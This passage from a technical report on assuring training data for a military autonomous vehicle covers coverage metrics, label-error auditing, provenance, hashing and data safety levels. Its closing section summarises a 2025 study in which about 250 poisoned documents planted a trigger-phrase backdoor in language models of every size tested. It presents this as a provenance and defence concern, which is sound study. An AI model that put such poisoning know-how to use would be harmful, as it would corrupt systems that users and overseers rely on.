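| Red | The ratio is outside expected limits | The green and yellow evidence, plus an account of how somebody will supervise or monitor the component |

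Nagy adds three guidelines. Primary attributes should have more instances than secondary ones, and secondary more than tertiary. Every group should have some instances. If a group makes up less than 5 per cent of the attributes, engineers should consider merging it with another. The program sets the boundaries between colours, so a green result means only that the data met the program's own expectation. Setting the boundaries early at least prevents the developers from moving them to suit the data they have.

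Nagy tried both measures in a "sandbox", a mock acquisition program with a mission planner and autonomous vehicles. A random generator produced 15,000 simulations for five classes and 17 attributes. One class, LT, had a TSAT score of 80 per cent, which Nagy calls high. On the StAR-n grid, two classes were green, two were yellow and one was red.

The paper justifies ranking attributes on the grounds that training data would otherwise have to cover 9,580 combinations, but a check shows that this figure is wrong.

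| Class | Attributes | Sum of the row's entries | Row total as printed | Possible patterns of present and absent attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT | 10 | 801 | 821 | 1,024 |
| MT | 11 | 3,362 | 3,384 | 2,048 |
| UT | 11 | 1,156 | 1,178 | 2,048 |
| MR | 10 | 2,006 | 2,026 | 1,024 |
| DP | 10 | 2,006 | 2,026 | 1,024 |
| Sum | | 9,331 | 9,435 | 7,168 |

The printed row totals add up to 9,435, not 9,580. Each total also exceeds the sum of its row's entries by exactly the sum of the columns that list the numbers of attributes, apparently because of a spreadsheet error. More seriously, according to the paper, these combinations concern only whether each attribute is present, and ten attributes can be present or absent in just 1,024 ways. The entries match a calculation that picks some primary attributes and then fills the remaining places from all the attributes left, including other primary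 ones, which counts many combinations more than once. Counting each once gives 1,483, so the 15,000 simulations could have included about ten examples of each. Nagy's wider argument for setting priorities still holds once attributes take numerical values, because there are then far more combinations than anyone can simulate.

A bigger problem than the arithmetic is that the paper does not compare the scores with the accuracy of trained models. Nagy concludes that the measures can assess the quality and quantity of training data. The sandbox does show that engineers can calculate them and use them to start useful discussions with developers, but the paper gives no evidence that a class at 80 per cent performs better than one at 50, or that a green class fails less often than a red one. The requirement to submit success rates alongside the scores brings performance into the review, but it doesn't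 validate the scores.

StAR-n also conflicts with advice from Salay and Czarnecki. It gives more data to the conditions that a component normally meets, while they want better representation of higher-risk inputs, which are often rare. Nagy's approach makes sense when simulation time is short and most failures would come from ordinary operation. For a vehicle that could kill a soldier lying in a rut, higher-risk inputs need more data than they would get in proportion to their frequency.

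### The Air Force targeting algorithm

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives an example of what can happen when the data in use differs from the training data. In December 2021, Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described a two-part test of an experimental target recognition program. In the first part, the program had to find one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique view. In the second, it had to find several missiles using a different sensor that looked down from nearly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" in the second part, although it put its own accuracy at 90 percent, and he blamed the training data.

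Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the story in its digest of 13 December, crediting Defense One, so the two reports are not independent and both rest on Simpson's remarks. Defense One gives no number of images and no exact accuracy for the first sensor, only that the program did well when conditions were perfect. The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, and any of the three could have caused the drop in accuracy, although people often tell the story as one about viewing angle. Later versions are even less precise, such as the one in Military Times, which describes the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson was talking about a test.

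Viewing angle is still a plausible cause. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports, from experiments with vehicle-mounted and roadside sensors, that perception depends significantly on how the viewpoint and domain of the training data compare with those of the test data. The RarePlanes result, where viewing angle had no detectable effect, doesn't contradict this. Satellites all look down from above, and the change from an oblique to a near-vertical view may be much larger than the differences among their viewing angles.

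The algorithm's confidence did not indicate the problem, but any measure based on recorded conditions would have revealed it if somebody had recorded the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles. The training set would have had an empty bin for near-vertical views, and every pair of values for those three factors in the second dataset would have been missing from the first. The program could then have collected more data or barred the algorithm's use with the new sensor.

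### Conditions that nobody listed

A coverage score measures only the conditions that engineers have listed. The supply vehicle's six factors still leave out clothing, so a dataset with only one uniform can cover 100 per cent of pairs. If the engineers add clothing as a seventh factor with four values, the number of pairs rises from 219 to 311. The same dataset contains 242 of them, so its coverage drops to 78 per cent. TSAT and StAR-n have the same limit, because engineers choose the attributes before they rank them.

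Distances in a feature space can identify isolated images without a list of conditions, but only among the images already collected. If nobody photographed a soldier in a rain poncho, there is no image to flag. Measures taken inside the trained network have the same limitation. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set with high neuron coverage may share the biases of the training set, because the neurons respond to features learned from that data.

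Finding unlisted conditions therefore requires data collected without reference to the list. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by De Gelder and colleagues for automated driving. Type I coverage, which resembles the measures above, is how much of the operating domain the recorded scenarios cover. Type II coverage is how much of the recorded driving the scenario categories cover. The supply vehicle's program could record ordinary supply runs with a human driver, without choosing the weather or the soldiers. Reviewers could then note anything relevant that the six factors fail to describe, such as ponchos on soldiers patrolling in the rain.

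The calculation that set the size of the verification data also applies here. If reviewers found no unlisted condition in about 3,000 independent approaches, that would support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one approach in 1,000 contains one. The claim would cover only the season, region and units that the program recorded, and only conditions that a person can notice. Reviewers could easily overlook the effect of a warm camera on image noise, for example.

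## Checking the labels

Coverage scores don't measure whether the labels are correct. A dataset can include prone soldiers at every light level, but if nobody drew boxes around them, the network can still learn to ignore them. When the data serves as the specification, a wrong label is a wrong requirement. An image of a soldier with no box specifies that the network should detect nothing. AMLAS treats this as a matter of accuracy and calls for developers to keep errors within acceptable limits, so they have to find out how many labels are wrong and what kinds of errors they contain.

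Labels go wrong in four ways, not counting deliberate corruption, which is a problem of provenance. The kind of error matters because no single check catches every kind.

| Kind of error | Example for the supply vehicle | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A tired labeller skips a soldier in one image | A second labeller, an audit or an automatic search |
| Systematic error | Everyone at one contractor takes soldiers in ponchos for tarpaulins | An audit by people who trained elsewhere |
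| Ambiguity | Half the labellers think a dark shape in the dust is a soldier | Several labellers for each object, or a record made outside the image |
| Faulty rule | The instructions define a soldier on foot as someone standing or walking | A review of the instructions against the hazards |

A faulty labelling rule is the hardest fault to notice, because every label can comply with it. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled the pedestrians in part of KITTI, a well-known set of street scenes. For each box, labellers said whether it contained a real human and what that person was doing. The researchers multiplied the share who saw a human by the share who answered standing, walking or running. A person lying in the road therefore scores close to zero as a pedestrian, even if every labeller is sure it is a person. This was reasonable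 for the study, since KITTI has a separate class for people sitting down. But in training data for a vehicle that must not run over a soldier lying in a rut, the same rule would remove such people from the pedestrian labels, and comparing labellers' answers would not reveal the omission.

### Writing the instructions

The labelling instructions for the supply vehicle must define a soldier, how much of a soldier has to be visible, whether the box includes a rifle or a pack, and what to do in doubtful cases. Labellers should first try the instructions on a small batch. Someone responsible for the safety requirements then settles the cases they disagreed about and reissues the instructions. Each label carries the version number of the instructions its labeller used.

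*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 people in the car industry and in research to identify 18 types of labelling error. Some interviewees' guidelines were too vague. One said that the rules never strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", and nobody knew whether a person on a scooter counted. Another complained that labellers should not have to read 140 pages of guidelines. Labellers often did not know what the data was for, because requirements passed through several companies before reaching them. Four practitioners who reviewed the list considered systematic mislabelling, vague instructions and missing edge cases the most damaging. The study can't show how often any of these errors happens, but it suggests that an auditor should read the instructions before the labels.

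Even careful labelling instructions change once work begins. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has been used as a benchmark since 2012. They trained seven labellers in-house and expected earlier studies of the dataset to let them write reliable guidelines in advance. But the labellers kept raising new cases, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The team revised the class definitions repeatedly, then started a second pass over images it had already finished.

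In one revision that directly affects safety, the team stopped asking for every visible object and asked only for objects that a person notices on first viewing, because labels for tiny objects depended on how hard each labeller looked. Although this rule is sensible for a benchmark, it is a bad one for the supply vehicle, which is most likely to hit a half-hidden soldier whom nobody notices at first.

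### Measuring agreement

Once the instructions are written, two people label the same images without seeing each other's work. The share of images on which they agree is a simple score, but it can be misleadingly high when the thing they are looking for is rare. Here are invented results for 1,000 images from the supply vehicle.

| | B: soldier | B: no soldier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: soldier | 40 | 20 | 60 |
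| A: no soldier | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 images, or 96 per cent. But most of those are empty track, and two people who each answered "soldier" at random 6 per cent of the time would agree on nearly 89 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.96 - (0.06^2 + 0.94^2)}{1 - (0.06^2 + 0.94^2)} \approx 0.65.$$

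A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the images had contained a soldier, the same 96 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92. The actual kappa is lower because, as the table shows, when one labeller marks a soldier, the other does so only two times in three.

Kappa is easy to misread. Saeeda and colleagues report a kappa of 0.8 between the two researchers who coded their interviews and equate it with 80 per cent agreement. This is correct only if chance agreement is zero. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, a kappa of 0.8 means the coders agreed 90 per cent of the time. A program should therefore publish the whole table along with the score.

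Two labellers can reveal that an object is ambiguous but not how ambiguous. To measure the ambiguity, Penquitt and colleagues asked at least 11 people about each box and kept the share of votes as a "soft" label. Among pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall and outside the regions that KITTI tells users to ignore, 228 were missing from the original labels if a majority of votes was enough to count them, but only 97 if the threshold was 80 per cent. For the supply vehicle, it would be prudent to count a doubtful shape as a soldier when checking for missed detections, and to leave it out when counting false detections.

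No agreement score detects a shared mistake. If both labellers ignore prone soldiers because the instructions told them to, kappa is 1.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit has four steps. The program fixes what counts as an error, draws labels at random, has people who did not make them judge each one, and calculates what the result implies for the rest. The calculation is the one that set the number of verification approaches. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the chance of finding no errors among 300 random labels is

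$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

An auditor who finds no errors in 300 labels can state with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent or more would produce a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. For a sample with no errors, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. A single error in the 300 labels raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

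The bound applies to the dataset as a whole. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 labelled soldiers are lying down at night. A random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. If the boxes for all 1,000 were badly wrong and the rest were right, the overall error rate would still be only 1 per cent. The table shows what clean audits of different sizes would establish, assuming the group makes up exactly 1 per cent of each sample.

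| Labels audited, with no errors found | Prone soldiers at night among them | Bound on all labels | Bound on prone soldiers at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 3 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 at random | 30 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 at random | 300 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 300 prone soldiers at night | 300 | None | 1% |

Auditors need about 300 labels from the rare group to get the same 1 per cent bound for it. Sampling the group directly takes a hundredth as many checks as waiting for those labels to turn up at random. A bound of 0.1 per cent would need nearly 3,000 labels, more than the group contains, so the auditors should check all 1,000. They should also pick the group from the drive records, which show who lay down where. If they use the posture labels instead, they will miss any prone soldier mislabelled as kneeling.

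An audit of existing boxes also misses any soldier who has no box, so the supply vehicle's fifth dataset requirement is that people relabel whole images.

Auditors also make mistakes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, had one person label images from another benchmark without seeing the existing labels. This gave an estimate that 41 per cent of the existing labels were wrong, and correcting for errors the person had missed raised it to 57 per cent. On those figures, the auditor caught only about seven in ten wrong labels. If such an auditor finds no wrong labels in a sample of 300, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.4 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that a perfect auditor would support.

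### Automatic search and the ten test sets

Since wrong labels are usually a small minority, engineers would like a program to point them out. The best-known demonstration is from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They searched ten widely used datasets by a method called confident learning:

1. Train a model and have it estimate the probability of each class for examples that it did not train on.
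2. Use these probabilities to estimate how often an example of each true class carries each label. The share for which the two differ is the estimated error rate.
3. Rank the examples by the probability of the given label minus that of the likeliest other label, and flag that share from the bottom of the ranking.
4. Show each flagged example to five people, and count the label as wrong if fewer than three of them accept it.

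| Dataset | Content | Flagged labels that people confirmed as wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15 of 100 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 54 of 275 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 585 of 2,235 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 458 of 2,360 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 2,916 of 5,440 | 5.83% |
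| QuickDraw | Sketches | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 82 of 93 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 725 of 1,310 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 275 of 307 | 1.35% |

The average error rate was 3.3 per cent, and people confirmed that an average of 51 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong. Deleting flagged labels automatically would therefore have removed many correct ones, probably including unusual views that a model most needs to learn. Of the 2,916 wrong ImageNet labels, only 1,428 had a single clear replacement. For the rest, the five people accepted both labels on offer, accepted neither, or could not agree.

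These rates are minimums, because nobody checked the labels that the search did not flag. In their full relabelling of ImageNet, one of the most studied datasets in the field, Volkov and colleagues found an error rate of about 12 per cent, roughly twice the 2021 estimate. They also found that a third of the images need more than one label. Some of the difference between the two estimates comes from how each study defines an error. Guo compared this relabelling with an older one and found that the two agree for only 86 per cent of images on whether the original label is right.

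### Missing boxes

ImageNet's original labels name one class per image, but a detection dataset can also omit objects, and this error matters most for the supply vehicle. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled images from four detection datasets and found up to 60 per cent more objects than the original labels included. That figure is for KITTI and includes objects in regions that the original labellers deliberately skipped.

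When small and doubtful objects are counted, missing objects are the main source of error in all four datasets, as the study concludes. Under its stricter setting, which keeps only objects at least 40 pixels tall that at least 80 per cent of labellers agreed on, badly placed boxes outnumber missing ones in three of the four. In KITTI, missing boxes fall from 57 to 2.4 per cent of the original total. An engineer should therefore convert pixels to metres before judging how much these figures matter, because a soldier who is 20 pixels tall may be far beyond stopping distance or may be lying down nearby.

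The 2025 KITTI study is closer to the supply vehicle's case because it dealt only with pedestrians. Depending on the criteria, between 18 and 49 per cent of the pedestrians were missing from the original labels or had badly placed boxes. The researchers then tested how well automatic searches could find these errors by running a detector over the images and looking for confident detections where there was no label. The searches found hundreds of errors in less time than people needed to draw boxes, but missed up to 66 per cent of the errors. Much of this shortfall comes from the detectors, since a search cannot flag an unlabelled soldier whom the detector also misses.

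The 2026 study confirmed the weakness on all four datasets. On real errors, specialised search methods that had done well on artificial ones did worse than simply ranking unmatched detections by confidence. At its best setting, on KITTI, the ranking found 62 per cent of the errors, and 57 per cent of its suggestions were right. Automatic search is a good use of a correction budget, but a clean result is poor evidence that the labels are right, particularly for prone soldiers if the detector learned from data that omitted them.

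Correcting labels can also make them worse. The researchers' cheapest procedure, which asked only "is this a pedestrian?", introduced more errors than it removed. Asking separately whether the object was human and what it was doing took longer but worked better.

### Labelling by models

Labelling teams increasingly start from a model's suggestions. Volkov and colleagues gave their labellers proposed boxes and classes, and they describe a test on difficult images where GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, disagreed with the human labels. The labellers adopted its answer, wholly or in part, in about half of the cases and kept their own in the rest. The team concluded that people and models together do better than either alone.

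Labellers who see a suggested label may stop checking the image carefully. One researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that labellers "over-trusted tool outputs". Penquitt and colleagues measured a similar effect by asking about the same objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised the suggested class's share of votes by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects but had no such effect for KITTI's road users, perhaps because a car is hard to mistake for anything else. A soldier under a camouflage net is probably more like the kitchen objects, so a program that uses suggestions should also label some images without them and compare the results.

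Models are weaker still as the only auditor. In a benchmark of difficult photographs, one person's labels indicated that 10 per cent of the original labels were wrong. Guo's two model judges put the figure at 4 per cent and missed most of the errors the person had found.

### Errors in the verification data

A wrong label in the training data may do little harm. If a labeller missed one kneeling soldier among hundreds, the network can still learn from the others, and if the errors do harm the network, a test with correct labels can reveal the problem. No later test checks the verification labels, which are used to decide whether the component passed.

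Suppose a labeller overlooks a soldier in one of the supply vehicle's verification approaches, and the component fails to detect the same soldier. The record shows an empty track and no detection, which counts as a success. If the labeller instead draws a box around a log and the component reports nothing there, that counts as a miss. Somebody will investigate the miss because it threatens the approval, and will find the bad label. Nobody investigates successes, so the label errors that survive a review will tend to be those that make the component look better than it is.

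About 3,000 approaches without a miss support the claim that the component misses fewer than one soldier in 1,000. If the only evidence for the labels is a clean audit of 300 approaches, up to 1 per cent of the approaches could contain an unlabelled soldier, and in the worst case the component missed them all. The defensible bound on missed soldiers is then 1.1 per cent, eleven times the limit. The joint confidence also falls, though it is still at least 90 per cent. A program with only 3,000 verification approaches can avoid this problem by having independent people check every one.

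Mistakes shared by the training and test labels are worse, because a network that learns them scores higher on the test. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the original benchmarks. But if the share of mislabelled test images in ImageNet rose by just 6 per cent, a small network that scored worse than a larger one on the original labels would score better on the corrected ones. The 2026 detection study also reports largely stable rankings, though its KITTI results are an exception. Three detectors trained on the original KITTI labels beat Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, by a wide margin when scored against those labels. When scored against the new labels, Grounding DINO came first of the six detectors tested. Part of the reversal comes from the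 regions that KITTI ignores, but it shows how much a score can reflect familiarity with a dataset's conventions.

The labels on difficult images need extra checking. Many teams build a hard test set from images that models get wrong, and AMLAS encourages testers to look for such cases. Guo collected the 1,892 ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61 per cent had a wrong label, against 11 per cent of the whole set, and only 11 per cent were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that every model had misclassified. The difficult benchmark on which the model judges did badly avoids this problem. Its builders had people select clear images after the models had failed, and its error rate is no higher than ImageNet's.

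Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, show how to put such checks into a safety argument. They say test data must be unseen during development, representative of the intended use, and correct in linking inputs to outcomes. Each requirement becomes a claim supported by evidence. In their traffic-sign example, the evidence for correct labels comes from a confident-learning search, human checks of the flagged labels, and a record of how many labels were wrong and corrected. Assessors can rerun the whole procedure.

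That evidence alone counts only the errors somebody found, and a long list of corrections could mean either that the dataset is clean or that it is bad and many errors remain. Jöckel and colleagues therefore add a separate step that estimates the remaining faults and includes the estimate in the test result. The 1.1 per cent above is a crude estimate of this kind. The paper demonstrates only the search for errors, so each program still has to develop the estimation step, which is the harder half of the argument.

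### Labels for defence imagery

*Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026) describes a contractor that labels data for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government. The contractor has a $708 million NGA labelling contract and a 95 per cent accuracy standard, and is bringing in AI agents to speed up both labelling and quality checks. These details come from the companies. Accuracy of 95 per cent may be good enough for searching an archive, but it would allow 150 wrong labels in 3,000 verification approaches. A safety reviewer would also want to know whether missing objects count as errors, and whether the agents that check the labels are independent of those that propose them.

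For some sensors, the correct label is hard to determine. *xView3-SAR* (2022) describes a set of satellite radar images for a competition led by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and Global Fishing Watch, a group that tracks fishing vessels. Competitors had to find ships, including "dark" ones that do not broadcast their position. Ships and rocks can look alike on radar, and the paper gives a stretch of Icelandic coast as a difficult example. The dataset's makers therefore compared what people saw in the images with records from ships' transponders, which makes a label strong where the two agree.

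Some labels come from automated sources alone, and nearly all of these are in training data that no person labelled. They are better placed there, because a wrong verification label does much more harm than a wrong training label. According to *FAD-SAR* (2024), which used the dataset, each label also records its source and a confidence level, so a tester can report results for the strong labels separately. But the best labels belong to ships that are easy to track by other means. Dark ships, which the competition was about, have no transponder record to match, so their labels depend mostly on somebody's reading of a radar image.

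The supply vehicle's program can check its labels better because it can stage approaches. If each soldier carries a satellite positioning receiver, the program has a record of everyone's position that doesn't depend on the camera. In a gust of dust, a labeller might not see a soldier 25 metres away and draw no box, so the component's failure to detect the soldier would count as correct. With the receiver data, it counts as a miss. If such misses occur within the permitted visibility, relabelling will not help, and the vehicle needs another sensor or a stricter limit on dust.

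## Provenance and control of the dataset

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people have done to it. A soldier's satellite receiver gives a good label only if the program can show that its position record belongs to the same drive as the images, and that nobody has edited either since. The audits of coverage and labels also depend on provenance, because an audit of one version of a dataset establishes little about another. With a good record, a reviewer can confirm that the developers used the same images the auditors examined.

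### What the record contains

| Entry | Example for the supply vehicle | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Drive 212, vehicle 3, camera serial number 0417 | Compare with the vehicle's maintenance log |
| Collection conditions | Time, position, visibility readings, photographs of the lens test | Recalculate the sun's elevation from time and position |
| Transformations | Version 2.3 of the cropping script cut each image to 1,280 by 720 pixels | Rerun the script on the original and compare |
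| Labels | Labeller 14 used version 5 of the instructions; labeller 9 corrected one box | Read the change log |
| Version | Release 7 of the training data, with a list of every file | Recompute the hashes |
| Access | Who could add, change or delete files, and when they did | Compare with the storage system's own log |
| Trained model | Data release, training script, settings, random seed, software and hardware versions | Train the network again and compare the weights |

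A provenance record is more convincing where a second source could contradict it. A reviewer can check an image's time stamp against the direction of the shadows, but has to trust whoever typed "clear weather" into a form. The program also has to keep the original images, because nobody can rerun a cropping script on the originals once it has overwritten them.

A cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, makes the list of files checkable. Changing one pixel changes the string, and with a modern hash nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that has the same string. The program hashes every image and label file, lists the results in a manifest, and then hashes the manifest. The manifest's hash identifies the whole release, because adding, deleting or altering any file changes it.

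The program should keep the hash where the people who handle the data cannot change it, or have an authorised person sign it digitally. Otherwise, somebody who replaces an image can replace its hash too. Even a well-protected hash shows only that the files have not changed since somebody computed it, so it cannot detect bad labels that were already in the release.

The link from the trained model back to the data is harder to check. Training uses random numbers, generated from a number called the seed, to set the starting weights and shuffle the images. With the same data, code, settings and seed, a second training run should produce identical weights. An independent team could therefore retrain the model and compare the hash of its weights with the hash of the weights on the vehicle. A match would confirm that the vehicle's weights came from the approved data.

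In practice the two sets of weights often differ slightly. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. In single-precision arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Developers can usually force a fixed order, but this slows training. The delay seems worth accepting for a SwCI 1 component, because a reviewer who gets slightly different weights cannot easily tell whether rounding or a different dataset caused the difference.

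### One changed line and a million changed images

Configuration control of source code similarly records each change's author, date, reason and reviewer, and a tool shows the lines that differ. If a programmer lowers the supply vehicle's braking threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, the reviewer can see that boxes scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 will now trigger the brakes, so the vehicle will miss fewer soldiers but make more unnecessary stops. The reviewer also knows to rerun the tests for P1 and P2, the limits on missed soldiers and false detections.

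Suppose that release 8 of the training data replaces a million images. The manifests list which files changed, but one person spending five seconds on each image would need almost 1,400 hours, or about 35 working weeks, to look at them all.

A dataset is hard to control partly because of its size, and partly because nobody can tell how replacing even one image will affect the network without retraining it. The same is true of deleting the kneeling soldiers. A reviewer can therefore use version control to see what changed in a dataset about as well as in code, but not to predict the effect of the change.

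A large change to a dataset is easier to review if a script made it. If a script brightened every image in a million-image dataset, a reviewer can read the script and inspect a sample of the results. If people chose or relabelled the images one at a time, the reviewer has to rely on audits and on counts of the images in each operating condition before and after the change.

### Data as a source of hazards

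The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) is the latest edition of British guidance that treats data as a distinct part of safety analysis, alongside hardware and software. Wrong or misused data has contributed to accidents in which aircraft tried to take off from the wrong runway, ships ran aground and patients received too much radiation, though the Club concedes that, strictly speaking, data cannot cause harm.

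Five of the guidance's six principles adapt the software safety principles that Banks and Ashmore also used. The sixth requires programs to maintain the other five through every change, reuse and new purpose. For example, if the army reused the supply vehicle's images for a faster vehicle with a higher camera, the argument for the dataset would need to be reviewed again.

Analysts list the program's data, such as its training images, labels and drive records, and ask what would happen if each item lost a property that safety depends on. The Club names 24 properties and says the list is not exhaustive. They fall roughly into six groups.

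| Subject | Properties | Example of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and detail | Integrity, accuracy, resolution, fidelity, consistency | One team records distances in feet and the others in metres |
| Amount | Completeness, continuity, "Goldilocks" (neither too much nor too little) | A disk fault deletes the last third of a night drive |
| Time and order | Timeliness, lifetime, priority, sequencing | Images stay in use after the army changes its uniform |
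| Origin and checking | Traceability, history, verifiability, analysability, explainability | Nobody can tell which drive produced 4,000 images |
| Access and use | Format, availability, accessibility, intended destination, clarity | The developers can open the verification images |
| Withdrawal | Suppression (never used again), disposability | A batch withdrawn for bad labels returns in the next release |

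Each risk then gets a data safety assurance level (DSAL) from 0 to 4 that indicates how rigorously the program should demonstrate the relevant properties. The 2026 edition describes its process as substantially unchanged from the 2025 edition, in which the Safety-Critical Systems Club gave this default matrix.

| Severity | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
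| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Significant | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Major (includes a single death) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Catastrophic (several deaths) | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Analysts assign "likelihood" here by judgement, not as a failure rate. They consider how directly an error could lead to an accident, how much the system relies on the data, and how easily people could prevent, detect or correct the error. They grade each applicable factor and take the lowest grade. The Club admits that this may seem odd. It allows credit only for safeguards that are in place.

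For the supply vehicle, a collision that kills one soldier is "major". Missing boxes in the training labels could lead quite directly to such a collision, but the test on verification data might detect the problem, so the likelihood is medium and the level is 3. If nobody checks the verification labels, missing boxes there have a high likelihood and level 4. The method therefore supports auditing verification labels more rigorously than training labels.

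Taking the lowest grade can also be too generous. If many other people or systems check the data, the likelihood drops to low, which cuts the level from 4 to 2. A contractor with forty labellers might claim this reduction even if all forty follow the same faulty instructions. A reviewer should ask whether the extra checks could catch the error in question.

The 2025 edition recommends measures for each level. These are the ones that bear most on provenance.

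| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Authentication of the data's origin | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tracing through the supply chain | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
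| Hashes and digital signatures | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Comparing an update with the previous version | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Check by a separate person or system | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |

Comparing updates is a practical way to handle the million changed images. The reviewer compares the files that actually changed with the supplier's list of changes and investigates any that the supplier did not declare. Partitioning, another recommended technique, transfers less well to machine learning. It keeps different parts of the data separate so that when one part changes, the program doesn't have to revalidate the rest. Staff can avoid repeating a label audit on unchanged images this way, but they still have to retest the network because its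 weights depend on all the training data.

The tables also need some adapting because they list hashes and signatures only under "dynamic" data, so a program that classifies its training images differently could overlook these measures. The Club warns that software assurance levels do not map directly to DSALs. Meeting DSAL 4 would give the supply vehicle's program well-controlled data, but the guidance provides no way to equate that with the code analysis required at SwCI 1.

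### When simulated images count as evidence

Simulation is attractive because the most dangerous scenes are rare, and staging them can be expensive or unsafe. A simulator also has the exact position of every soldier, so it can draw exact boxes around them. Unless it is programmed not to, it will also draw a box around a soldier completely hidden by fog. In its 2025 notes on machine learning, the Club accepts simulated training data as a way to gain control and cut cost, but says the issue is then how realistic the data is. It also warns that adding many rare events could make the component perform worse in ordinary conditions.

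The provenance record for each simulated image needs to include the simulator's version, the scene description, the settings and the seed. It should also identify any real recordings the builders used to tune the simulator. The Club advises against using data from the same simulator for both training and independent verification. If the simulator renders dust as a smooth grey haze, the network can learn to see through smooth grey haze, and it will then score well on a test with the same haze.

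For verification, simulated images must not only look realistic but also make the component fail when real ones would. The program can test this by staging real approaches, recreating each one in the simulator, and running the same component on both. Here are invented results for 200 pairs.

| | Detected in simulation | Missed in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected in reality | 180 | 2 | 182 |
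| Missed in reality | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Total | 194 | 6 | 200 |

The simulator gives the right outcome for 184 pairs, or 92 per cent, but it reproduced only 4 of the 18 real misses. The component missed 9 per cent of real approaches and 3 per cent of simulated ones. The 16 disagreements split 14 to 2. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a split this uneven would occur only about four times in 1,000 if real and simulated approaches were equally hard. With this simulator, 3,000 simulated approaches without a miss would provide very little evidence about P1.

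Passing such a comparison supports a simulator only for the conditions the program staged. According to the Club's notes, heat, humidity, ageing and faulty installation all affect sensors, and a simulator tuned on new cameras may reproduce none of these effects. The difficulty is greatest for scenes that nobody can stage, because there are no real images to compare, and these are the scenes where simulation is most useful. Simulated images are easier to accept as training data, because a test on real images can show whether they helped. As verification data, they should count only for conditions close to those where the program has made the comparison, and the program should report their results separately.

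### Tampering and the 2025 poisoning result

Provenance can make tampering harder to carry out and easier to trace, but cannot rule it out. Someone with legitimate access can add a doctored image before anyone computes its hash, and every later check will confirm that the doctored image is the approved one. The 2026 guidance therefore requires programs to analyse separately the unintended behaviour that malicious data could cause.

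An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to poison a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

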